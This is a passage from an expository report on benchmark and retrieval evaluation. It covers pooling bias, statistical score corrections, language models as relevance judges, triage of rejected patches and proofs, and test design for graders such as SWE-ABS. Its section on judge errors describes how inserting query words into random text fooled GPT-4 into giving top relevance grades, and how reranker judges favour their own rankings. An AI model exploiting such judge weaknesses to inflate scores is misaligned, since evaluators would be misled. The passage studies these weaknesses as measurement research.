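corrected score = reviewed average + λ × (grader's average over all outputs − grader's average over the reviewed ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. Researchers estimate the best λ from the data, and this estimate falls towards 0 if the grader's verdicts are useless.

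A decent grader saves reviewers a good deal of reading. With the 200 reviews in the middle row, the standard error of A's score is about 22 tasks. Without the grader, reviewing 200 randomly chosen outputs from A would give a standard error of about 31, and getting down to 22 would take roughly 370 reviews. This is usually the correction to choose for comparing a few systems, but it depends on proper sampling. Kawano and colleagues point out that PPI doesn't fix the bias in their experiment with rejected responses, because outputs that reach reviewers for an unknown reason can't be treated as representative of the rest.

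Scores by category are harder to correct, because 100 reviews spread over 20 categories leave five in each. Kawano and colleagues move each category's estimate towards a value predicted from all the categories, giving the prediction more weight when the estimate is less certain. If true scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 points and a category's own estimate has a standard error of 20, the estimate gets a weight of 10²/(10² + 20²), or 0.2, and the prediction gets 0.8. The method improved accuracy on both of their datasets. Doing the same across *systems* would be risky, because it would move an unusual system's correction towards those of the other systems.

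### Webber and Park's common topics

Retrieval researchers had the same problem with borrowed corrections. They could add the average loss from the leave-out-uniques test to a new system's score, but this assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones. Webber and Park (2009) call that assumption problematic in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*.

Adding back the average loss can leave an unusual run's score far too low. For Buckley's AQUAINT run, adding back the average loss of 3.2% would raise the unpooled score only from 0.202 to about 0.209, roughly a tenth of the way to its full score of 0.266.

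Webber and Park propose measuring the loss on the new system itself:

1. Choose a small set of *common topics*, and have assessors fully judge the results of every system on them, old and new.
2. On those topics, compare the new system's score under the full judgments with the score it would get if it had not contributed. The difference is the bias against it.
3. Use that difference to adjust its score on the remaining topics, where its results have never gone to assessors.

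Suppose a new system scores 0.30 on ten common topics with full judgments and 0.25 without its own contributions to those judgments. If it scores 0.22 on forty older topics, adding the 0.05 difference gives an adjusted score of 0.27. The common topics have to be typical of the older ones, for the same reason that an audit can't sample only hard tasks.

Webber and Park tested the method by repeatedly resampling TREC data. It markedly reduced the error in scores even with relatively few common topics, and the error kept falling as they added more, as one would expect of an average. If a system's loss varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error of its mean loss is 0.025 with ten common topics and 0.013 with forty. *System scoring using partial prior information* (Ravana, Park and Moffat, 2009) develops a related method that balances a system's scores on incompletely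 judged queries against a limited number of complete ones.

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, reviewing a sample of failures is more efficient than reviewing common tasks. If reviewers read A's outputs on 50 common tasks, only about 18 will be failures, and the standard error of the correction will be about 50 tasks. Reviewing 50 randomly drawn failures instead would halve that error. Common tasks make more sense when understanding the task takes most of the time. A physicist who has spent a day working out one problem can read ten systems' answers to it fairly quickly, but would need ten days to review answers to ten different problems.

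### Corrections without new judgments

Sometimes nobody is available to make new judgments, as with an old collection whose assessors have left. In *Splitting Water*, Lipani, Lupu and Hanbury (2015) developed a way to correct precision using existing judgments. Besides precision, they use *anti-precision*, the share of a run's top results that assessors judged not relevant. In the toy pool from the first section, system N has a precision at 5 of 0.40 and an anti-precision of 0.20, because two of its five documents have no judgment. Run B, whose documents all have judgments, has a precision of 0.60 and an anti-precision of 0.40.

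N has less precision than B but also fewer known mistakes, so its unjudged documents may deserve some credit. Lipani and colleagues estimate how much by merging the new run with the pooled runs and observing the effect. They also calculate an indicator of whether to correct the score at all, which is sensible because a correction adds its own noise. In the common-topics example, a correction with a standard error of 0.025 would add more error than it removed for a system whose true loss was 0.01. On 15 TREC collections, their method reduced errors in both scores and rankings.

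*The Solitude of Relevant Documents in the Pool* (2016) improved on these estimates by using the fact that a run's probability of adding new relevant documents follows a log-normal distribution. Most runs add few and a small number add many, which would also help explain why the average loss on AQUAINT was so uninformative about one odd run. For recall, Lipani's *On Biases in Information retrieval models and evaluation* (2018) estimates the bias by simulating the absence of a pooled run, which brings back the assumption that Webber and Park objected to.

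Like condensed lists and bpref, these corrections use only the existing judgments, so they can't show whether a new system's unjudged documents are mostly relevant or mostly irrelevant. The average error over many runs can still fall, as it did in these experiments, but those runs also came from TREC. The corrections take little effort and are worth running to check how fragile a ranking is, but they are weak evidence about a system unlike any in the pool.

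### Sampling judgments for later reuse

Organisers who are still building a collection can make later corrections easier by choosing which documents to judge at random, with known probabilities. Suppose they judge the 100 most promising documents in a pool of 1,000 and a random tenth of the other 900. Assessors find 60 relevant documents in the first group and 5 in the second. Each of those 5 had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it counts as ten, and the estimated number of relevant documents in the pool is 60 + 50 = 110. Dividing each observation by its probability of selection is called *Horvitz–Thompson estimation*, and it is right on average as long as no document's probability is zero.

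In *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016) apply the same idea to any measure that adds up contributions from individual documents, such as precision or DCG (nDCG before it is divided by a perfect ordering's score). A document's weight in the estimate is its importance in the system's ranking divided by its probability of selection. To compare systems, they choose the probabilities that make the estimated differences as precise as possible. This generally cut the number of judgments needed by at least half compared with earlier sampling methods.

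*Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Li and Kanoulas, 2017) updates the sampling probabilities as judgments arrive, so that assessors see more documents from the runs that are doing well. Some older methods also favour good runs but choose documents deterministically, which finds relevant documents quickly but is less fair to the other runs. Li and Kanoulas sample at random and use the weights to correct for favouring good runs. Measures that divide one estimate by another, such as average precision, still have a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

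They also list reuse by new systems, without added bias, among the advantages of sampling. But they sample from a pool, so a document that no pooled run returned cannot be selected. Schnabel and colleagues state that every document that could contribute to a system's score must have a selection probability above zero. A new system that finds documents outside the pool violates this condition, and weighting cannot make up for the missing judgments.

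### Buying judgments on demand

The remedy is to sample from the new system's own output when it arrives. Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues did this in *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population* for systems that extract facts from documents, such as that Carrie Fisher is a child of Debbie Reynolds. NIST runs an annual competition for these systems in which annotators label all participants' pooled predictions, so any new facts a later system finds count as wrong.

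Chaganty and colleagues first measured the bias in the 2015 competition by removing each team's unique predictions, as in the leave-out-uniques test. They scored the systems by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of all true facts that a system finds). When a fact could come from any document, the median loss among the top 40 systems was 2.05 points. That is more than the largest gap between neighbouring systems, 1.5 points, and about twice a typical published improvement. Under the official rules, which also check the passage that a system cites for each fact, the median loss was 15.5 points. A reference misses more correct predictions when they have to match it in more detail, much as narrow tests reject correct code.

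Their *on-demand evaluation* labels a random sample of each new system's predictions but reuses earlier labels where it can. For a simplified example, suppose a new system extracts 200 facts, 150 of which an earlier system also extracted. A random sample of the earlier labels shows that 80% of those 150 are correct. Annotators then need to label only a sample of the other 50, and find 60% correct. The new system's precision is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, whereas the old convention would have counted the 50 new facts as wrong and given it 0.60. The full method uses *importance sampling*, which weights each old label by how likely the new system's sample was to include that prediction. It also calculates how many new labels are needed for a chosen margin of error, and a system that resembles its predecessors needs fewer.

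In a simulation on the 2015 data, the method removed the bias and reduced the variance. Chaganty and colleagues then opened it to the public as a service and evaluated three systems for about $150 each. Checking a predicted fact cost about $0.18, compared with $1.60 for each fact that annotators found by reading whole documents. They still needed some of the more expensive work, because measuring recall requires a sample of true facts that includes ones every system may have missed. A pass-or-fail benchmark doesn't measure recall, so its organisers need only the cheaper kind of check.

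That check takes much longer for code or proofs. If an engineer needs half an hour per patch, reviewing 100 failures and 100 passes from each of A and B takes 200 hours. Reusing reviews helps most when systems give the same output. If two systems give the same final answer to a physics problem, one review covers both and can't change which of them is ahead. Two working patches for the same bug are seldom identical, so an engineer usually has to read both.

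## Judging the new output, by people or by language models

Correcting a score from a sample of reviews leaves the reference unchanged, so the next system that finds the same answers needs another correction. A more direct remedy is to judge every answer from a new system that the reference lacks, add the verdicts to the reference, and rescore every system against it. Human assessors are too expensive to do this for each new system. A language model can judge a passage for a fraction of a cent, which makes the remedy affordable in retrieval if the model's verdicts are good enough.

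### Extending the pool one system at a time

In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase test this procedure:

1. *Pool.* Take each starting system's top 100 documents for every query and merge them without duplicates.
2. *Judge.* Have a language model (GPT-4.1) read each document beside its query and grade it 0, 1 or 2 for relevance.
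3. *Reuse.* Score every system with this one set of judgments.
4. *Extend.* When a new system arrives, judge only the documents that no earlier system returned, then rescore all the systems.

Precision at k and DCG stay fixed as the pool grows because they depend only on a system's own top k documents, which already have labels. Recall, average precision and nDCG also divide by a quantity that depends on all the relevant documents in the pool. In the toy pool from the first section, adding d6 and d7 left run B's precision at 5 at 0.60 but lowered its average precision from 1.00 to 0.60. Run A's average precision over its three documents fell from 0.67 to 0.40. Both average precision scores shrank by the same factor, so B stayed ahead. Extending the pool can never reorder the old systems on a single query.

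Adding newly found relevant documents to the answer key can change how older systems rank on average recall over several queries. Suppose two queries have four known relevant documents each. System X finds three for the first query and one for the second, so its average recall is 0.50. System Y finds one for the first and two for the second, for an average of 0.375. A new system then finds six more relevant documents for the first query, none of which X or Y found. X's average drops to 0.275 and Y's to 0.30, so Y now ranks above X although neither system's output has changed.

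The order in which systems are added to the pool seems to matter little in practice. Nelson and colleagues added 11 systems in 500 random orders on each of four datasets. The only pairs of systems that changed places in the ranking had final nDCG@10 scores within 0.001 of each other.

Judging the 11 systems separately would have taken 1.9 million judgments, and pooling reduced that to 650,000. It saved between 65% and 67% of the judgments on every dataset. The bank also used the method to compare 62 search configurations for a news question-answering system, which took 766,350 judgments and cost about $800 in total. Reuse there reached 80%, partly because many of the configurations were variants of the same few models. An unusual system shares fewer documents with the others, so adding it requires more new judgments.

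### Agreement with human rankings

Nelson and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's ranking of the 11 systems with the ranking from each dataset's published human labels:

| Dataset | Human labels per query | Pairs of systems in the same order | Kendall's tau | Change in nDCG@10 under GPT-4.1's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | about 1 | 91% | 0.82 | +2% to +46% |
| FiQA | about 3 | 89% | 0.78 | +29% to +74% |
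| FinRAGBench-V | about 1 | 89% | 0.78 | +29% to +76% |
| TREC-COVID | about 1,300 | 78% | 0.56 | −18% to +9% |

No dataset reaches the usual standard of 0.9 for tau, but with 11 systems, three reversed pairs are enough to miss it. By the researchers' count, 20 of the 27 disagreements involved pairs that the human labels couldn't order reliably either. (The pair counts they report add up to 29 disagreements.)

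Agreement is weakest on TREC-COVID, which has by far the most thorough human labels. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the gap between a general-purpose model and biomedical specialists. Agreement is better on the other datasets, but their labels cover only one to three documents per query, which makes them a poor standard, as the problems with MS MARCO showed. TREC-COVID has only 50 queries, though, so its result is also the noisiest.

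The researchers had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejudge the whole TREC-COVID pool. The two models' rankings by nDCG@10 had a *Spearman correlation* of 0.89 (another measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical). GPT-4.1's correlation with the experts was only 0.69, so a second language model is a weak check on the first.

Tests with more systems have gone better. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) reviews results for UMBRELA, an open tool that prompts a language model to grade passages. Its rankings of runs from five years of a TREC track had a tau of 0.87 to 0.94 with the human rankings. When a second set of people judged an older TREC collection, their rankings had a tau of 0.90 with the original ones, so using UMBRELA changed the rankings about as much as using different human assessors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian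 Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises research that found lower agreement on individual topics. A good overall ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that the model was right about any particular kind of query.

### Training a judge on earlier judgments

Researchers were filling gaps in relevance judgments automatically well before they had language models to do it. In 2007, Buttcher and colleagues trained classifiers on a collection's existing judgments and used them to label the unjudged documents. The classifiers learned which words are typical of the relevant documents for a topic. This method gave more accurate evaluations than bpref, a measure that ignores unjudged documents, especially when there were many human judgments but they were strongly biased against some systems.

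A classifier trained on a biased pool may learn the pool's bias. Buckley's unusual AQUAINT run is some evidence that this needn't happen, because the run used words from already judged documents to find many new relevant ones. The full text of a relevant document contains many useful words that aren't in the topic's title.

Classifiers also need enough relevant examples, which are rare in a random sample of documents. Rahman and Elsayed (2018), in *Efficient Test Collection Construction via Active Learning*, use the classifier to select which documents people judge next, either those with the least certain predictions or those predicted most likely to be relevant. They retrain the classifier after each batch of judgments and repeat the selection. This approach did much better than a baseline that reproduced the 2007 method with randomly chosen documents.

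In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges of documents in conversational search, where systems return especially varied documents. They removed the judgments of documents that only one system had returned, had a model label those documents, and measured how far the system moved from its original rank. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, systems with more unjudged results moved further.

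GPT-3.5 grades more generously than people do, and mixing its labels with human ones favours whichever system has more of them. Suppose two systems are equally good, and people would call 30% of either system's results relevant but the model would call 45% relevant:

| Who judges the results | Old system's precision | New system's precision |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | 0.30 | 0.30 |
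| The model judges 40% of the new system's results | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| The model judges 80% of the new system's results | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| The model judges everything | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A generous judge favours the systems that the old convention penalised for being different. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore advise having GPT-3.5 rejudge the whole pool when a system has many unjudged results. The rankings they produced this way had a tau of 0.86 with the human rankings on one collection and 0.90 on the other.

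The researchers preferred a small Llama model for filling gaps because it ranked systems close to their original positions however many gaps there were. Something other than good judgment may explain this result, because with the same kind of prompt, Llama's labels agreed with the assessors' hardly better than chance. After the researchers trained Llama on some of the human labels, its agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from below 0.1 to between 0.62 and 0.73.

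Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, take this training further. They start with monoT5, a neural model that reranks search results, and train a small separate add-on for every topic, using the judgments of the one person who assessed it. The add-on is meant to learn that person's idea of relevance for that topic and nothing else. In one experiment, they kept up to 256 human judgments per topic and filled in the rest by different methods:

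| How the gaps were filled | Agreement with human labels | Ranking correlation, nDCG@10 | Ranking correlation, nDCG@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not relevant | −0.34 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Prompted language models | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.64 to 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| One classifier per topic | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) The classifiers clearly led at depth 50, but at depth 10 their lead over the best prompted models was often not statistically significant. The gaps in this experiment were random, which makes them easier to fill than the gaps a new kind of system leaves. But the classifiers also did well when the researchers withheld whole runs. With only three or four runs in the pool and enough training labels, the ranking correlation was still around 0.95.

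### Errors that language models make as judges

Overrating is the best-documented fault. Over three years of the same TREC track, UMBRELA rated 14,961 documents not relevant, compared with 17,376 for human judges, and gave the top grade to 3,063, compared with 2,429. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models label passages as relevant or not relevant. The models overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%.

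The usual reply is that lenient grading does no harm if it benefits every system equally, since a uniform false acceptance rate preserves their order. The experiment by Gienapp and colleagues supports this, since the prompted models were lenient towards all the systems and kept them roughly in order. The high tau values for UMBRELA also support it.

Nelson and colleagues also call the inflation in their results approximately uniform, but their figures only partly support this. On FiQA, GPT-4.1's labels raised one dense system's nDCG@10 by 29% and BM25's by 74%. If two systems with true scores of 0.40 and 0.30 were inflated at those rates, they would appear to score 0.516 and 0.522, and the worse one would lead. Some of the inflation on FiQA must be deserved, because its human labels leave out relevant documents. On TREC-COVID the average change was almost zero, but individual systems' scores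 changed by anything from −18% to +9%.

BM25 had the largest increase on both FiQA and NQ, which fits another known weakness of language models as judges. They can label a passage relevant because it contains the query's words. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, inserted queries into passages made of random words. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top grade. Many of the other models made the same mistake, though GPT-4o mostly avoided it, and the measures of overall agreement that researchers usually report didn't reveal the problem. BM25 ranks passages by matching words, so it tends to return real passages that contain the query's words without answering it.

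Nelson and colleagues tested five embedding models both alone and combined with BM25, and their per-system figures allow a rough check. Adding BM25 increased the inflation for all five models on FiQA and NQ but reduced it for all five on FinRAGBench-V. Query words may therefore explain part of the pattern, but not all of it.

Yu and colleagues also tried the reverse, taking irrelevant passages and adding a sentence that answered the query without using its words. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was about orange cyprinids increasing in size. Most of the models gave these passages one of the two middle grades and rarely the top one. A middle grade is defensible for an irrelevant passage with one useful sentence. But some models gave the top grade to similar passages when the added sentence was only the query itself, which doesn't answer anything. Pooling is already unfair to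 systems that find relevant documents containing few of the query's words, and a judge like this would also disadvantage them.

Clarke and Dietz argue in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) that judges may also favour rankers built on similar models. A model that grades documents can also rank them by putting the highest grades first. If a system does this with the same model and prompt as the judge, the judge will score its ordering as perfect, however bad the grades are. In their real-world example, a team reranked a TREC baseline with a language model's relevance grades, and the run rose from 9th place to 4th under human assessment and from 7th to 3rd under automatic assessment. The rise was about the same under both, so most of it seems to have been a real improvement.

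*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) provides stronger evidence. When the researchers used rerankers as judges, each rated its own ranking highest, followed by those of rerankers from the same family, and then the rest. Compared with UMBRELA, many of these judges also overestimated BM25. A preference for text written by a language model would be a different bias. Yu and colleagues report that Balog, Metzler and Qin found no general sign of it in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025).

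Gienapp and colleagues argue that their classifiers avoid circularity because each works for only one topic and so can't serve as a general ranker. This holds as long as nobody builds the classifiers into a search system. But the classifiers start from monoT5, which is a reranker, so their judgments may favor systems that use monoT5, and this would be worth checking.

Human labels seem to anchor a judge mainly when it is trained on them. In the same experiments, adding eight judged examples to the prompt did not consistently improve language models' judgments, and it made one model much worse. Gienapp and colleagues recommend training on 100 to 200 judged documents per topic. A benchmark problem with one reference solution has far fewer, so this reply is much weaker outside retrieval.

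### Deciding which proofs and patches people read

An organiser can afford to have a model judge every new passage, but not to have an engineer spend half an hour on every rejected patch. People's time has to go to the failures most likely to be correct. One way to sort them is:

1. Set aside outputs that fail for a reason independent of the reference, such as a patch that breaks an existing feature.
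2. Group outputs that give the same answer, so that one verdict covers them all. Start with any answer that several unrelated systems gave, because they are less likely to have made the same mistake and the reference may be wrong.
3. Have a language model name the requirement that each remaining output violates and point to where the task states it. If it can't, send the output to a person.
4. Have people also read a random sample of the outputs that the model dismissed.

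Suppose a system has 300 failures. The first step removes 120, and grouping reduces the other 180 to 130 distinct outputs. The model finds a violated requirement in 90 of these and none in the other 40. People read the 40 and a random 30 of the 90, which takes 35 hours instead of the 150 needed for all 300. If 3 of those 30 are correct, about 9 of the 90 probably are, and the organisers can decide whether to read the remaining 60.

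The last step guards against a model that dismisses unfamiliar methods. Sending people only the cases where the model is unsure would be cheaper, but the models that Yu and colleagues tested were over 95% confident in their simple relevance verdicts whether they were right or wrong. Consistency was more informative. When the researchers showed two passages in both orders, the models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of the pairs. When they gave the same answer both times, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. Those were small models judging passages, but asking twice with the material rearranged is an easy precaution with any model. (For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had agents investigate each suspicious task several times before a researcher decided.)

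Using a judge from a different developer than the solver is also sensible, though the evidence on favouritism is mixed. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had a GPT model and a Gemini model grade explanations from four models. On one measure, each judge scored its own family slightly higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the four models in the same order. Even a clear difference can be hard to interpret because it may come from better answers as well as from bias, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out.

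The circuit study used the lower of the two judges' scores so that neither judge could inflate a result. That is the wrong rule for finding correct work that a reference has missed. If two judges each independently reject 10% of correct outputs, requiring both to accept raises the false rejection rate to 19%. When the judges are choosing which outputs people will read, an output should go forward if either judge accepts it.

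### Adding accepted solutions to the reference

Once adjudicators accept an output, it can be used as a reference for grading later ones. A new final answer can be added to the list of accepted answers. For proofs, the grader can compare each attempt with the accepted proof it most resembles. In the earlier example about p² − 1, if the proof that starts from 6k ± 1 were stored, later proofs that start the same way could be graded with a marking scheme that fits them.

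Storing a patch doesn't change the grading by itself, because the grader runs tests and doesn't compare patches. The organisers have to change the test it failed, then check that every accepted patch passes the revised tests and that the patches adjudicators rejected still fail. This check is a reason to keep rejected outputs too.

A mistaken acceptance does lasting damage, because every later system that makes the same error gets credit for it. A second reviewer is worth the cost before an output becomes a permanent reference, even if one was enough to settle a single system's score. (If a benchmark keeps only one best answer, people can compare the new output with the current one, as Arabzadeh and colleagues proposed for MS MARCO.)

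### Rescoring old systems and versioning the key

Gienapp and colleagues state that a score from an enlarged set of judgments isn't comparable with an old score that counted unjudged documents as wrong, so both the old and new systems need to be scored on the enlarged set. In incremental pooling, this only requires recomputing the old systems' scores, because their top documents already have labels. In a benchmark, the old systems' failures usually haven't been adjudicated, so that has to be done before rescoring.

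Suppose an old system passes 60 of 100 tasks, and 7 of its 40 failures are correct. A new system passes 58, and 6 of its 42 failures are correct. Two of the old system's 7 correct failures match outputs from the new system.

| What the organisers have done | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Graded both with the original key | 60 | 58 |
| Adjudicated the new system's failures only | 60 | 64 |
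| Regraded the old system's stored outputs with the enlarged key | 62 | 64 |
| Adjudicated the old system's failures too | 67 | 64 |

Stopping at the second or third row would rank the wrong system first. For a fair comparison, the organisers therefore need to review the old systems' failures as well as the new system's. After that, they need to review only the failures of each system they add.

Rescoring is possible only if the organisers have kept every system's outputs. Epoch AI could correct a FrontierMath grader's mistake by regrading stored answers. Organisers should also publish each score with the version of the key used to produce it. For each version, they should record which references changed, why, and who approved each change, along with the exact model and prompt behind any automatic verdict.

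Language models can change between releases, so Nelson and colleagues fixed the version of GPT-4.1 and its settings. They suggest rejudging a sample whenever the judge is replaced. Even with the version and settings fixed, GPT-4.1 gave the same grade only 93% to 96% of the time when it rejudged documents from three of the datasets. The organisers should therefore store the verdicts, because rerunning the judge would change some of them.

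If organisers correct the answer key whenever a developer complains, this favours those who complain most. It is fairer to collect disputes, review failures from every system on the leaderboard, and release all the corrections in one new version.

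## Writing graders that accept any valid solution

Reviewing disputes fixes an answer key only after the grader has rejected correct work. Task builders can prevent many of these disputes by choosing a grader that depends as little as possible on any one solution.

### Six kinds of grader

The six kinds of grader below are ordered from least to most dependent on a single solution. A builder should generally use the first one that suits the task.

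*Checking a certificate* is possible when an answer contains its own evidence. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a fifth power is never the sum of four positive fifth powers. The counterexample 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ can be confirmed with arithmetic, whatever method produced it. The checker needs only a few lines of code and very little compute, but its author may forget a condition. If it didn't require positive numbers, 0⁵ + 0⁵ + 0⁵ + 1⁵ = 1⁵ would pass. A checker that substitutes each returned value into an equation also won't detect a missing value, and a missing value was the bug in the sympy-18199 task. Many questions have no answer that can be checked this quickly.

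*A formal proof checker*, such as the one for the language Lean, verifies every step of a proof, so any valid argument passes. But it checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may not match the original question. In the earlier problem of proving that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3, if the builder writes "some prime" in the formal version, the single line 5² − 1 = 24 proves it. A subtler error can arise in Lean because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. The builder therefore needs someone fluent in both the mathematics and the formal language to check the statement. Solvers must also write their proofs formally, and a correct proof in ordinary prose gets no credit.

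*Tests of stated behaviour* run a program and compare what it does with what the task asks for. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark where coding agents keep building on their own code, graders may compare an agent's output with that of the standard SQLite database program. They inspect the source code only to enforce rules the task states, such as which programming language to use. Whoever writes the grader still has to separate the task's requirements from the reference program's incidental behaviour. For example, a database query that doesn't ask for sorted results may return its rows in any order. Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody chose. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes two programs that both passed a benchmark's tests but answered 159 and 167 for the same list of seven numbers. It is easy to try more inputs, but it may take a lot of work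 to find the right result for each one.

*Several independent references* let a grader accept an output that agrees with any of them. They can also expose a faulty key. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark on reviving old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. They now investigate the benchmark whenever several separately generated programs agree with one another but not with the key. They also warn against checking a reference program with its own answers, and work out some answers by hand instead. Each extra reference takes about as much work as the first, and the set still misses any approach that none of the reference writers took.

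*Expert review against requirements* needs no reference solution in principle, but reviewers often rely on one when the requirements are vague. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, reviewed 77 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but behaved differently from the gold patch. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. One of the 51 fixed an error in saving a chart to a file. The reloaded chart had no drawing canvas with this patch but had one with the gold patch, and the issue didn't specify which was right. Between 5% and 71% of the 77 patches could be correct, depending on the undecided cases.

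Review is also the most expensive option, because one reviewer may not be enough. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 of the patches.

*Similarity to one solution* takes the least effort to check and depends most on the reference. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, collected 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct, ten of which turned out to be wrong. Of the other 247 patches, 87 differed from the human-written patch in more than formatting and comments, so a text comparison would have rejected about a third of the correct patches. A looser measure of similarity can accept wrong patches. Two of the ten wrong patches inserted the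 same statement as the human patch, but one or two lines too early, and the program ran out of memory on some inputs.

### Repairing a narrow test

The tests for pylint-4551 import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions. The builder can rewrite them to check the diagrams that the user asked for:

1. Write a small Python file containing a class with an attribute declared as a string.
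2. Run pyreverse on the file from the command line, as a user would.
3. Check that the attribute appears in the diagram with its type, ignoring spacing and the order of entries.
4. Confirm that the test fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch.
5. Confirm that it also passes with a working patch that uses different function names, and fails with a plausible wrong one, such as a patch that labels every attribute a string.

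The rewritten test works however the programmer has organised the code. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the Redis database, where a script could pass a number in scientific notation to a command that accepts only ordinary whole numbers. One correct patch changes how scripts write numbers, and another changes a conversion rule in a different file. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value can accept both patches, but a test that looks for a call to a particular helper function may reject one of them.

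Alternatively, the builder can keep the original tests and state the interface in the task. The solver needs to know the function's name, which file the tests import it from, what arguments it takes and what it returns. Stating the interface takes less work than rewriting the tests, and it is the right choice for a function that other programs will call. For an internal helper, though, it gives away part of the design. Wu and colleagues point out that additions like those in SWE-bench Pro change the agent's task, and they recommend reporting the source and date of such additions.

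### What stricter tests cost

A benchmark's tests can both accept wrong patches and reject valid ones, and fixing one fault may worsen the other. When a patch has to pass every test, adding tests can only shrink the set of accepted patches. The newly rejected patches may be wrong, or they may be valid but different from the gold patch.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages, mainly with GPT-5. In the first, *coverage-driven* stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, then writes new tests. It reviews these for details tied to the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program identifies the lines of code that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test runs yet.

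A test can run a line of code and still miss a mistake in it, so the second stage is *mutation-driven*. GPT-5 writes *mutants*, altered versions of the gold patch that should be wrong but still pass the original tests. In one task, a program has to recognise the word "NO" in a data file whatever its capitalisation, and the mutant recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No". Three language models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the gold patch. If it does and still passes the tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If it behaves the same but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

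The second stage has a weakness because the models compare mutants with the gold patch. If the issue leaves some behaviour open, a mutant that handles it differently may be valid, but GPT-5 may write a test to reject it. The equivalent mutants are a weak safeguard if they are too similar to the gold patch. The one the paper describes in detail differs from the gold patch only in a comment.

The review step also missed some narrow tests. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests tied to the gold patch. One task was to fix a crash in pytest when it displayed certain data. The gold patch happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every patch to do the same, although this limit wasn't in the issue. Yu and colleagues revised or removed these tests before calculating their main results. They call 53 out of 500 a false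 rejection rate of 10.6%, but that is the share of tasks with such tests, not the share of valid patches rejected.

They used the revised tests to recheck 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All of the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the revised ones. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Without the 53 repaired tasks, the number of rejections is 1,683, so about a tenth of the tasks account for 501 rejections (23%). The original tests for those tasks may have been weaker than most, but those tasks are still the obvious place to look for remaining false rejections.

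The researchers treat all 2,184 rejected patches as wrong without establishing that they all are. They read 100 of them and sorted them by type of error, but none of their six categories was for correct patches. Their main example is also debatable. It comes from an issue about changing how Django passes a database password to another program. A new test supplies a password that isn't a string, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to one. The gold patch does, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords of other types.

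The formula for observed scores shows how much the missing error rate matters. Suppose an agent truly solves 70% of the tasks, and the two sets of tests have these invented error rates:

| Tests | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 40% | 78.5% |
| Strengthened | 15% | 10% | 62.5% |

These are almost exactly the top agent's two scores, yet the second is nearly as far from 70% as the first. The real strengthened tests may be much better than this, but the drop in the score can't settle it. (It also couldn't have been a rise, because the researchers rechecked only patches that had already passed.)

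The process cost about $1,250 in model use, or $2.50 a task. This doesn't include the time people spent reading the tests for 500 tasks, which is how they found the 53.

### Testing a grader on known solutions

Builders can measure both kinds of error by running a grader on a pool of solutions that they already know to be correct or incorrect. SWEPatchTest, released in October 2026, does this for tests written by coding agents. Its 619 tasks come with 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches, which Lu and colleagues collected from many different models. An agent writes tests for the issue, and the researchers run them on every patch in the task's pool:

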